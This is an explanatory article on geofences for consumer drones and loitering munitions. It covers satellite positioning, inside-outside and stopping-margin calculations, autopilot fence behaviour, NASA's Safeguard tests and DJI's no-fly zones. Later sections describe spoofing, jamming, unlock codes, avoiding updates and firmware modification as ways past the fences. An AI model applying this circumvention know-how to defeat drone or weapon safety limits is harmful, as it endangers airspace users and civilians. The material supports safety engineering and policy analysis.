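# Geofencing of drones and loitering munitions, and how it is defeated

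## What a geofence is and what it depends on

A geofence is a geographic boundary that exists only in software. When a vehicle reaches it, the software gives a warning, refuses a command or manoeuvres the vehicle. Freight and shipping companies use geofences to manage their fleets, and makers of small drones build them in to keep customers away from airports, prisons and power stations. For armed forces and their suppliers, the purpose is to limit where a weapon may attack. Some weapons can now pick their own targets after launch, and that area is one of the few things a person can still decide beforehand.

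### Drones, munitions and arming

A drone's autopilot, also called the flight controller, is an onboard computer that reads the sensors and drives the motors to keep the drone level and on course. It runs firmware, the software that sits permanently in a device and performs its basic functions. In most commercial drones, the geofence is also software on this computer.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can search an area for a target before crashing into it. Bode and Watts, who surveyed 24 of these weapons for a 2023 report, counted nearly 24 producer states by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017. Most manufacturers say that an operator watches through a datalink and must authorise each attack. But many analysts regard the Israeli Harpy, originally built to find and destroy radars, as an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated it selects and attacks targets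 without further human intervention.

The US Department of Defense has used nearly the same definition since its first policy on the subject, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department kept the definition when it reissued the policy in 2023. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what the term means. One difficulty is that the same weapon can count as autonomous or not. Bode and Watts cite the Kargu-2, a loitering munition. Its maker advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" but later, after a UN panel suggested that the weapon had attacked on its own in Libya, insisted that an operator performs every mission.

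Arming a warhead switches it from a safe state, in which it cannot detonate, to one in which it can. A munition can fly a long way unarmed, so a designer can choose to limit where it flies, where it arms, or where it may attack.

### How a receiver finds its position

Most geofences get their position from satellite navigation (GNSS), such as the American GPS, European Galileo, Russian GLONASS or Chinese BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez et al., 2026) gives a delay of about 77 milliseconds for a Galileo satellite directly overhead, which works out to about 23,000 kilometres.

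Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a point near the Earth's surface if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite *i* it has one equation:

ρᵢ = √((xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²) + b + εᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, and (x, y, z) is the receiver's. The receiver's clock error, in metres, is b, and εᵢ is the error left after correcting for the satellite's clock and atmospheric delay. Each satellite gives one equation, and there are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so the receiver must pick up at least four satellites at once.

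This calculation does not establish who sent the signal. The receiver times each arrival by matching a known pattern, the ranging code, and in the older open civil signals both the codes and most of the data are predictable. Galan-Figueras and colleagues explain that this predictability lets an attacker forge a signal that makes the receiver calculate a false position and time, which is called spoofing. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, leaving the receiver nothing to calculate with. Those signals are already weaker than the receiver's own background noise when they reach the ground. Spoofing now disrupts aircraft and ships near conflict zones every day.

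Galileo has offered some protection against spoofing since July 2025, through an operational cryptographic check on the data in its open signal. The ranging codes in that signal still lack such a check. An attacker can also record genuine signals and retransmit them after a delay, and *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) raises this possibility even for authenticated signals.

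### Four steps, and where they fail

In every geofence, the vehicle estimates its own position and its software compares that estimate with a stored boundary. If the vehicle is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, the software triggers an action. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) described the version that the Chinese manufacturer DJI then put in its quadcopters. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through the phone app and would not enter them.

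The comparison has to run ahead of the vehicle, because a moving drone needs room to stop. At NASA, the US space agency, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, accordingly asked for a system that recognises an impending violation early enough to prevent it, with an allowance for the time that a human pilot takes to react. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the aviation authorities' term for a drone and its equipment.)

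A geofence relies entirely on the vehicle's position estimate. If a drone hovers over a runway while its receiver computes a position ten kilometres away, the geofence detects no violation and does not act. An enemy can cause such position errors, and so can buildings that block or reflect satellite signals. Dill and colleagues call the reliance on satellite navigation a single point of failure and judge that satellite navigation alone cannot guarantee the accuracy needed to keep a drone inside its limits.

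Even a drone that knows its position correctly needs an accurate map. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) notes that a boundary drawn too wide shuts drones out of places where they may legally fly, while one drawn too tight lets them into places where they may not. Boundaries also go out of date. The US Forest Service reported 15 drone intrusions that complicated aerial firefighting in the 2014–2015 wildfire seasons, and a permanent map of airports and prisons would not have shown those fires. DJI's 2015 update added temporary restrictions for this reason. Keeping boundaries current is harder on a battlefield, because the front line moves and civilians may enter an area after an officer has drawn its boundary.

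The software can change. An owner may alter the firmware so that the comparison never runs or its result has no effect, and someone who captures a weapon can do the same, with more time. The manufacturer can also change the software openly. DJI (2025) announced that its no-fly zones in the United States would become warnings that January, and DroneDJ (2025) reported that the change applied to the rest of the world from November. A drone that would not take off beside an airport in 2015 might, after an update, only display a message there.

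A geofence also depends on the drone being able to act on its commands. A motor or control surface can malfunction, and bad weather can carry a drone across a line that its software has correctly detected. A more often overlooked weakness is that the geofence in a typical commercial drone shares its sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot. Dill and colleagues write that "if the autopilot system fails, the geofence fails". They recall an August 2010 incident in which an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an American military drone, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into the protected airspace around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a set of slides by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues from the same NASA group, cites a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and warns that an unreliable system can take an aircraft to places where no pilot would send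 it.

### Keep-out and keep-in, fail open and fail closed

A keep-out fence forbids entry to an area, such as the zone around an airport. A keep-in fence forbids leaving an area or acting outside it, as with a farmer's spraying drone that must stay over its own field. Open-source autopilots offer both. In ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot that *DesCert* (2022) takes as its test system, these are called exclusion and inclusion fences. The two types can also be combined. Safeguard, a prototype device that Dill and colleagues describe, accepts one keep-in region and any number of keep-out regions inside it.

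Keep-out and keep-in fences differ most in what happens when someone overlooks a place. If a hospital is missing from the list of keep-out areas, the fence doesn't stop the drone from flying over it. A keep-in fence excludes everything outside its edge, including villages nobody thought of, and this is the kind people mean when they speak of approving an area for a weapon. It doesn't protect anything inside the edge, so a school in the middle of an approved area needs its own keep-out fence, or a person who knows the school is there.

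Neither kind determines what should happen when the position is missing. A geofence that fails open lets a drone without a satellite fix take off as usual, and one that fails closed keeps it on the ground. Electric locks are designed the same way. An emergency exit normally fails open, so that it unlocks in a power cut, because trapping people is worse than letting someone in. A bank vault fails closed and stays shut. Hobbyists flying in narrow valleys, where terrain can block satellite signals, will dislike a geofence that fails closed, but airport managers will prefer it.

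Refusing to operate is less simple once a drone is in the air. If it loses its position fix over a crowd, hovering, landing and cutting the motors each carry a risk. A warhead is easier to handle because it can stay unarmed, but the munition carrying it still has to come down.

American policy leans towards failing closed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), observed that the earlier text had limited only time, not geography. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June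 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg News report.

A fail-closed lock keeps a weapon disarmed when its receiver has no position, as happens under jamming. It does not by itself protect against spoofing, which gives the receiver a false position. If that position is inside the permitted area and nothing else on board contradicts it, the lock will open as designed. Failing closed also gives the enemy an easy defence, since jamming alone is enough to disarm the weapon.

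### Careless owners, enemies and the weapon's own software

Dill and colleagues trace flights into forbidden areas to three causes: pilots who mean to do it, pilots who do not know better, and systems that lose some capability in flight. Commercial fences mainly address the second cause. DJI says it introduced its system to stop owners "unintentionally" entering restricted airspace, and has since described it as a tool for education and never for enforcement. That description suited the company, which was then removing the hard limits, but it also fits the task. A careless owner does not transmit false signals or rewrite firmware, so all four steps of the chain run undisturbed, and a message on the screen is often enough. A fence that turns back nine in ten such owners has largely achieved its purpose, even though it does not stop them all.

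An enemy looks for the cases in which a fence fails. Once it finds a way to defeat the fence, it can use that method again on every weapon of the same type, and tests against chance faults are a poor guide to how often this will succeed. The Pentagon's directive accounts for the difference by requiring that weapons function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The enemy can also attack the fence in several places. It can interfere with the weapon's position data from a distance, but to tamper with the software it needs a captured weapon or access to the supply of updates.

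The weapon's own software can also fail without any enemy action. The program that steers the weapon or picks its targets may contain a mistake or, if it relies on AI, behave in a way its operators did not foresee. A geofence helps then only if the fault does not affect it, which is hard to be sure of when the fence runs on the same processor and uses the same sensors. NASA engineers proposed having a very simple, separately tested system enforce the limits while the complicated one flies within them. This principle makes sense for weapons too, although the simple system still needs the correct position.

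The importance of a geofence depends on how far the weapon can fly. Among the loitering munitions for use against people that Bode and Watts examined, endurance ran from 15 minutes to six hours and range from 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850 square kilometres, roughly five times the area of Greater London. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. A geofence would at least limit where it could strike. Commanders already use areas to manage other fires, as in the kill box, a defined volume of ground and airspace in which agreed conditions permit attacks. States have so far set no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons, and a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with a decision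 to keep talking for two more years. The question is whether a location check can keep a weapon inside an approved area when the enemy has every reason to falsify the location and the people who approved the area no longer control the weapon.

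## How a fence is computed and enforced in flight

The drone's computer repeats the fence check throughout the flight, using limits the operator loaded before take-off. Even comparing a position with a boundary has awkward cases, although Hayhurst and colleagues call the system "conceptually simple".

### Inside or outside

To check a circular fence, the computer calculates the drone's distance from the centre and compares it with the radius. PX4, another open-source autopilot, offers this as its basic fence, a cylinder around the drone's home position with a maximum radius and height. Rivers and property lines seldom follow circles, and according to PX4's *Geofence*, operators can also draw polygons and mark each one as keep-in or keep-out. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* gives a limit of 70 corners per polygon.

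Ray casting is the common way to test whether a drone is inside a polygon. The software extends a line from the drone in a fixed direction, such as due east, and counts how many of the polygon's edges it crosses. Each crossing takes the line into or out of the polygon, and the line always ends up outside, so an odd count means the drone is inside and an even count, including zero, means it is outside.

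A field has corners at (0, 0), (400, 0), (400, 300), (200, 100) and (0, 300), in metres east and north of a gatepost, which makes it a rectangle with a V-shaped notch in its north side. A line drawn due east from a drone at (50, 200), in the western arm of the field, crosses the two sloping sides of the notch at 100 and 300 metres east and the field's eastern edge at 400. The number of crossings is odd, so the drone is inside the field. A line drawn due east from a drone at (200, 200), in the notch, crosses only the edges at 300 and 400. The number of crossings is even, so this drone is outside the field, although it is within the full rectangle.

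For an edge running from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) and a drone at (x, y), the computer checks that the two ends lie on opposite sides of the line and that the crossing point lies east of the drone. The crossing point is

x_c = x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

The eastern side of the notch runs from (400, 300) to (200, 100), so for a drone 200 metres north, x_c = 400 + (−100)(−200)/(−200) = 300.

The count can go wrong when the line passes through a corner. A drone at (50, 100) is inside the field, but its line passes through the bottom of the notch, where two edges meet. If the software counts that corner as one crossing, it gets two in total and wrongly puts the drone outside. A common remedy is to count an edge only if one end is strictly north of the line and the other is on it or south of it. Both sides of the notch then count, so the software gets three and correctly puts the drone inside.

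NASA put unusual effort into checking the code of Safeguard, its prototype fence device, because of errors like this. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes two methods running side by side, ray casting and winding numbers. The winding number method calculates the net angle an observer at the drone would turn through while watching someone walk the whole boundary. The result is a full circle if the drone is inside the fence and zero if it is outside. The team wrote the algorithms in a formal specification language and used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to find awkward geometries.

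Dill and colleagues proved many functions correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge, but they describe a complete proof of ray casting as quite difficult. Such a proof probably amounts to proving the Jordan curve theorem, which holds that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The completed proofs also assume numbers of unlimited precision, while a real processor rounds. To see whether rounding mattered, they ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each and compared the answers with the specification. Wherever the two disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge, where a navigation error of several metres would matter far more than rounding.

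Height adds two more comparisons, with a floor and a ceiling, but choosing which measure of height to use is difficult. Aircraft that share airspace usually measure altitude by air pressure against a common reference. This reference changes from day to day, and ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* warns pilots to set it for the day of the flight. If the barometer fails, ArduPilot can fall back on satellite altitude, with a suggested margin of 200 metres for inaccuracy, which is more than the maximum height permitted for most small drones.

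The software checks the current time against a fence's start and end times, so a closure over a wildfire can lapse when the fire is out. The time often comes from the satellite receiver, so false signals could affect this check as well as the position. When several areas apply at once, the software also needs a rule for combining them. If two keep-in areas overlap, ArduPilot by default declares a breach when the drone crosses the edge of either, even if it is still inside the other, according to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*. The operator can choose to merge them.

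### Room to stop

A drone that begins to brake at the boundary will end up on the wrong side of it. The fence therefore needs a buffer, and three distances make up its width. During the reaction time t, before the drone responds at all, it covers v × t at speed v. It then brakes at a rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/2a. The position estimate may also be wrong by some distance e. Adding them gives

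d = vt + v²/2a + e

A multirotor flying at 20 metres per second needs a margin of 80 metres to stop before the fence if it takes one second to react (20 metres), brakes at 4 metres per second squared (50 metres) and has a navigation error of 10 metres. The margin is 32.5 metres at half the speed and 250 metres at twice the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A reaction time of one second is realistic for cheap equipment. In *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026) fitted a small quadrotor with a low-cost receiver and reported a delay of 1,033 milliseconds from position fix to response. The receiver updated only once a second, which accounted for 1,000 milliseconds of the delay, while the boundary calculation took three. Ten updates a second would cut the delay to about 0.13 seconds.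 At 20 metres per second, the distance flown during the delay, which is the first term of the formula, would then fall from about 20 metres to under three.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so it has to turn. In a level turn, the wings must both hold the aircraft up and pull it round, so the turn radius is r = v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, φ is the bank angle and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, r is about 159 metres. An aircraft heading straight for the boundary gets that much closer to it before flying parallel to it. Adding 30 metres for the same reaction time and 10 metres for the same navigation error gives a margin of about 199 metres.

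Wind towards the boundary makes this worse. The quarter-turn takes a little over eight seconds, during which a wind of 10 metres per second carries the aircraft more than 80 metres further. A steeper bank of 60 degrees cuts the turn radius to a third, but the wings must then bear twice the aircraft's weight, which some small airframes cannot do.

Buffers also use up space. In a rectangular field of 400 by 300 metres, an 80-metre buffer on every side leaves the multirotor 240 by 140 metres, about 28 per cent of the area. The fixed-wing aircraft has no room. The same is true of any area an officer approves for a weapon. Either the weapon can use only the middle of it, or the line has to be drawn around a larger area than the officer intended.

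### What happens at the line

Designers choose from a short list of responses, and each has its own danger.

| Response | What the drone does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Flies on while the pilot gets a message | The pilot ignores it, has lost contact or intends the breach |
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | The battery runs down, perhaps on the wrong side of the line |
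| Return | Flies back to its home position or another chosen point | The route home crosses an obstacle or another forbidden area |
| Land | Comes down where it is | A road, a lake or a crowd may lie underneath |
| Cut power | Stops its motors and falls, with or without a parachute | The fall can injure people and destroys most drones |

PX4 ranks these actions from mild to severe in roughly this order, and if two faults occur together it takes the more severe action. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* acknowledges the main weakness of its ordinary fence, which acts only after the drone has crossed the line. Because cutting power is dangerous, the option to do so on a breach has no effect until the operator removes a separate software block.

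The development version, PX4 v2.0, adds a "contingency geofence", a line set a chosen distance inside the real fence that triggers a milder action. For example, a drone might hover at the inner line and lose power only if it crosses the outer one. PX4 recommends a gap of at least the v²/2a derived above for a multirotor, or the circling radius for a fixed-wing aircraft, with extra for tailwind, position error and slow response. The feature is off by default. If an operator sets a gap so large that it leaves no room inside the fence, the software does not detect this, and the drone is in breach wherever it goes.

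The two lines take their names from SORA, a risk assessment that many countries use to approve complex drone operations. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules, developed it. Under SORA, a drone that leaves its planned flight area starts a contingency procedure, such as holding or returning. If it also leaves the surrounding contingency volume, it starts an emergency procedure, which typically ends the flight. This kind of containment requires a fence to do more than warn the pilot.

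In ArduPilot, by contrast, a multirotor with obstacle avoidance set up will stop before it reaches the fence in some flight modes. Otherwise a breach triggers an action such as flying home. A fixed-wing aircraft by default heads for the geometric centre of the fence it crossed. In the notched field above, that centre lies in the notch, outside the fence, so an operator there would do better to set a return point manually, which ArduPilot allows. While the aircraft is responding to a breach, the software records any further breaches but does not act on them. This lets a plane descend below its minimum height to land, but it could also cross a different fence on the way home without triggering a new response.

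ArduPilot also lets the pilot turn off every fence in flight with a switch on the radio controller. If the pilot instead takes back control after a breach, the software sets a backup fence 20 metres further out, then another 20 metres beyond that. Operators can easily misunderstand this protection. In *Geofence breach no backup fences*, a thread on ArduPilot's user forum, Tom, who was writing safety procedures for custom drones, reported flying up to 200 metres past a fence without a second response. A developer replied that backup fences exist only for the cylinder around the home position, not for polygons, and conceded that the documentation probably needed correcting.

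### When the position is lost

Both autopilots limit what the aircraft can do when they lose their position. PX4 discards its position estimate if no sensor has measured speed or position for too long or, for a hovering aircraft, if the likely error grows too large. A multirotor in manual flight then switches to a mode that holds height but not position, so the pilot has to steer. In autonomous flight, PX4 tries to return home, which requires a valid position. If it can't, it tries to land, and if that also fails, it descends. A fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the signal comes back.

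PX4 never formally declares a fixed-wing aircraft's position invalid as long as the aircraft has a working airspeed sensor, even though a position estimated from airspeed alone drifts with the wind. A fence that relies on this estimate could therefore miss a breach. Operators can set an error limit beyond which the aircraft acts automatically, but in manual flight it only gives a warning.

According to ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence*, a copter with its fence enabled will not start its motors without a satellite fix. If it loses the fix during flight, the software turns the fence off. A copter that is flying itself then lands immediately so that it doesn't stray far outside the fence, but a pilot can take back control and keep flying without one. This is reasonable for a hobbyist, who can usually see the drone, but it would be a poor rule for a weapon because jamming the signal would turn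 off the fence.

ArduPilot also has an optional mode that prioritizes enforcing the boundary over saving the aircraft. Its developers built it for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules put the safety of the surrounding airspace first. On a fence breach, the plane sets its control surfaces to their limits, cuts the throttle and dives into the ground, and nobody can stop this once it starts. If the plane loses only satellite signals, it switches to a preset part of its mission, such as circling and then heading home. If it loses both its position and its link to the ground, the operator can have it crash immediately. A second, smaller processor on the autopilot board ends the flight if the flight software crashes and the main processor stops communicating.

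### A monitor that can overrule the autopilot

Like the separate fence NASA's engineers want, that small processor still acts when the autopilot has failed, though in a limited way. Engineers call this pairing of a simple monitor with a complicated autopilot a "simplex" architecture. The monitor has little code, so testing it thoroughly costs far less than certifying an autopilot to aviation standards. Young and colleagues hope that a fence of that quality would let regulators relax some of the rules that keep drones within sight of their pilots. In the rules it proposed in 2016, Europe's aviation safety agency had already recognised geofencing as fundamental to reducing risk.

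Safeguard follows this plan. It has its own processor and its own satellite, inertial and height sensors, and it can also take positions from a network of ground transmitters independent of GPS. The team wrote the software to NASA's standard for mission-critical spaceflight without a crew. During flight the device takes no input from the autopilot or any radio link. This protects it from faults elsewhere in the drone, but it also prevents anyone from sending it a new boundary after take-off.

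Safeguard keeps three boundaries around each area. The hard boundary is the real limit. The terminate boundary lies inside it, at a distance ε equal to the furthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary lies further in, at ε multiplied by a factor greater than one that the operator chooses. Both inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall, so at speed v, ε is roughly v√(2h/g). At a height of 30 metres, that is about 5 metres for a drone flying at 2 metres per second and 20 metres at 8 metres per second. Cutting power is the surest way to end a flight, but at height it can need a wider buffer than braking. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, ε is about 90 metres, while the same drone would need 50 metres to brake.

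The device has two output lines. The warning line goes to the autopilot so that it can stop the drone or turn it away. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism, such as a parachute release or a switch that disconnects the motors, because the autopilot itself may have failed.

NASA flew the Safeguard prototype over the streets of its Langley research centre in Virginia. In one series of tests, the engineers left Safeguard disconnected from the controls and sent a drone back and forth across the edge of a keep-in area. Young and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a keep-out zone above a road junction. Safeguard warned the autopilot, which turned the drone back, and the drone approached twice more, more slowly each time. The engineers then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond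 to the warning. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

*Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, describes 123 research flights between June 2017 and March 2018, only some of which carried Safeguard. When Safeguard signalled termination in those flights, other software on the drone told the autopilot to land. Landing is gentler than what Safeguard's design calls for, and it did not test the device's independence, because an autopilot that had really failed might not have responded. The flights also tested steering around a keep-out zone and then resuming the route, and one drone did this around two zones on both the outward and return legs. A safety pilot stood ready to take over throughout.

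NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight* describes a live test of the last resort, cutting the drone's power. After trial runs with Safeguard bypassed, the team adjusted the drone's speed for the wind so they could predict where it would fall, then flew it at a height of about 30 metres into a forbidden zone. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell into a net, damaged but perhaps repairable. The test showed that the mechanism works, but also how much the landing point depends on wind, which Young and colleagues list as an unsolved part of calculating ε. They were considering worst-case wind forecasts or a ban on take-off above a certain wind speed, and planned further tests on more types of aircraft and in rougher terrain.

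### Measuring how often fences hold

A test series with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Even after 100 approaches to a boundary without a failure, a true failure rate of 3 per cent would remain plausible. A useful measure of reliability also has to include false alarms, since a fence that cuts power at the slightest uncertainty would never let a drone leave its area but would drop working drones on people.

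*PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a study of fences for ground vehicles, scores a fence by checking at each moment whether the vehicle would cross the boundary within a set time if nothing intervened. If it would not, an intervention counts as a false alarm. If it would, the fence must intervene successfully. The study also measures the median distance that vehicles keep from the boundary. A small positive median is best, because the vehicle stays inside without losing much space. For weapons, the median would be the wrong measure, because it can be positive while some runs end outside.

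Recent work also tries to make the intervention smoother by using control barrier functions, which limit how fast a vehicle may approach the boundary according to the distance left. If the limit is one-tenth of that distance per second, a vehicle 1,000 metres away may close at up to 100 metres per second, and one 100 metres away at up to 10. The software overrides the pilot only when a command would exceed the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a test of this approach on a crewed F-16 research jet. The pilot flew straight at the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the jet would reach the fence and its minimum altitude together. The software banked the jet to about 60 degrees, away from the fence, at loads of up to three times the force of gravity, until the pilot took over some 40 seconds later. This single run, with a pilot on board, shows that the method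 can work on a fast aircraft, but not how often it would.

Azeem and colleagues similarly slow their drone in proportion to the distance remaining inside a one-kilometre warning zone. In simulation it always stopped at the line, at speeds from 5 to 50 metres per second, but they have not yet flown this part of the system. Their field trials tested a different step, in which a ground station jams the control link of a drone that has crossed the boundary. They report a 95 per cent success rate because the link broke in 19 of 20 trials; in the other, the transmitter was switched off. This rate does not show how often a boundary held, and the drone was on the ground in three of the five trials described individually. What a drone does after losing its link depends on its settings, and one that flies a stored route may not need the link.

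## DJI's no-fly zones and how users got round them

DJI put geofences on its customers' drones in 2013 and enforced them in most of the world for more than ten years. The company had 70 per cent of the consumer drone market in 2015, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016). Probably no other geofence has faced so many users who were careless, in a hurry or determined to get past it. NASA and the other groups tested their fences with a few aircraft, flown by people who wanted the fences to work.

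### From airport limits to the GEO system

DJI's first no-fly zones surrounded airports. The company added them voluntarily, when few countries had detailed rules for small drones. It took their shapes from Annex 14, an airport standard of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization. DJI used this template worldwide, but national regulators do not all close the same airspace around a runway, so the zones often differed from the law.

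DJI added new zones after incidents. In January 2015 a DJI Phantom quadcopter crashed in the grounds of the White House, and DJI then blocked flights around Washington. Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* puts the zone's radius at 15 miles (24 kilometres). In August 2015 drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days, as Leswing recounts. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but the bill stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who worked on drone cases, thought manufacturers were acting partly to hold off harsher laws.

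On 17 November 2015 DJI announced an expanded version, the GEO system. AirMap, an airspace-data startup, supplied the temporary restrictions for fires and stadium events. GEO also let owners unlock some zones themselves, because many had good reasons to fly there. An airline, for example, might want to inspect its own aircraft. Owners registered with a phone number and a credit card, which identified them to DJI but did not show whether they had permission to fly.

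DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from a maker of drone mapping software, describes four types of zone from the pilot's point of view. Some airports also had altitude zones, which limited how high a drone could climb.

| Type of zone | What a pilot had to do to fly there |
|---|---|
| Warning | Read a notice in the flight app |
| Enhanced warning | Confirm the flight in the app, without a verified account or an internet connection |
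| Authorisation | Unlock the zone through a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Obtain a release from DJI, which did not grant one for the most sensitive sites |

"No-fly zones" usually meant DJI's restricted zones, where a drone would not take off. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DJI's description of how the zones affected drones already in the air. A drone that reached the edge slowed down and hovered, and one that got inside anyway landed by itself while the pilot could move it only sideways.

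DJI hired people to review each request for release from its no-fly zones. Adam Lisberg, the company's communications director for North America, told Vice in 2017 that an answer could take several days. He had no figures for how many requests DJI had approved.

Each drone stored its own copy of the zone map, which pilots updated by connecting the flight app to the internet. The fence therefore worked without a phone signal, but a drone that stayed offline did not enforce zones that DJI had added since its last update.

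### The zones over Iraq and Syria

By early 2017 Islamic State, the armed group that then held the Iraqi city of Mosul, was dropping grenades and small bombs from modified quadcopters. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) quotes General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, on a 24-hour period in which 70 drones flew. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops below could fire back only with small arms.

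DJI added no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria between 25 and 27 February 2017, during the offensive to retake Mosul, IBTimes UK reported. The company did not announce them. Kevin Finisterre, who worked for the counter-drone company Department 13, first noticed them, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017), and the press reported the story in late April. DJI labelled the zones "special areas" on its map, according to Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*. Vice described a zone over nearly all of both countries, but Murison's *DJI GeoFences Parts of Iraq and Syria After Isis Attacks* (2017) described zones over numerous parts of them.

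DJI would not say whether a government had asked for the zones. Rassler, citing a Sky News report from early April, writes that the US-led coalition tried to cover all of Mosul with a no-fly zone for commercial drones to disrupt attacks by suicide drivers, whom drone pilots guided through the streets by radio or phone. This may well be the same measure as DJI's zones.

Islamic State's drone attacks continued after DJI added the zones, peaking in spring 2017 at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. In June a soldier fighting near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists that drones bombed his side's supply lines 15 or 16 times a day. In September observers reported only seven sightings, but by then Islamic State had lost Mosul and much of its other territory. The zones may have kept the spring peak lower than it would otherwise have been, but it is impossible to tell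 from the monthly counts because the ground war was changing at the same time.

Islamic State reportedly altered the drones' software or blocked their satellite reception to get round the no-fly zones, though Rassler is unsure how well this worked. It also built its own drones and had bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, so a block by one manufacturer could cover only part of its fleet.

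A no-fly zone applies to every drone of the brand in an area, whoever is flying it. Murison pointed out that the Iraqi army was also using drones for reconnaissance, and the Center for the Study of the Drone found that both governments and armed groups had Phantoms. Syrian rebels claimed as early as November 2013 to have shot down a government Phantom. Journalists also used drones in Syria. A no-fly zone could even favour the wrong side, since an army that kept its drones up to date would lose the use of them while a group that had altered its drones would not.

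### Four ways past the fence

The news from Iraq and Syria drew attention to an existing dispute between DJI and owners at home. Some owners saw the zones as an artificial lock on a machine they had paid for. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told Vice that a driver can choose to trespass and risk the penalty, whereas geofencing gives that choice to the manufacturer. The article warned that DJI might block flights over protests or factory farms if a government or a company asked. DJI already blocked flights near Tiananmen Square in Beijing.

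Lisberg admitted that anyone could go online and find ways to defeat the fence, and said DJI had never designed it "to be undefeatable". He said the company did not want an arms race with people who might misuse its drones. DJI also lost sales because some buyers chose makers that had no fence.

The easiest way to fly in a no-fly zone was to use DJI's own unlocking process. A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News in 2025 that the zones had never really prevented flights, since pilots could get an unlocking code with a few extra steps. The process relied on the assumption that anyone who gave a traceable identity had a lawful reason to fly. That is usually true of businesses, but the process did nothing to stop people who weren't afraid of being traced. For restricted zones, DJI's staff reviewed requests, and the delay mostly affected honest applicants, including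 the police and fire services.

Other owners flew with old data. The fence used the map stored on the drone, which could be out of date simply because the owner had neglected to update it. Vice reported that pilots also deliberately avoided installing firmware that contained the fence. DJI called its December 2015 update "mandatory", but it could not update drones that their owners kept offline.

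Changing the drone's settings or software took more skill. In 2017 at least one company was selling add-on chips that turned off the no-fly zones. The usual defence is to sign the firmware. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the firmware, and the drone checks it with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If anyone alters the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the drone will not install it. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a review of drone security, warns that unsigned updates let attackers run their own code and that settings in unprotected memory can be changed or deleted. It recommends that a drone check the integrity of its settings before using them.

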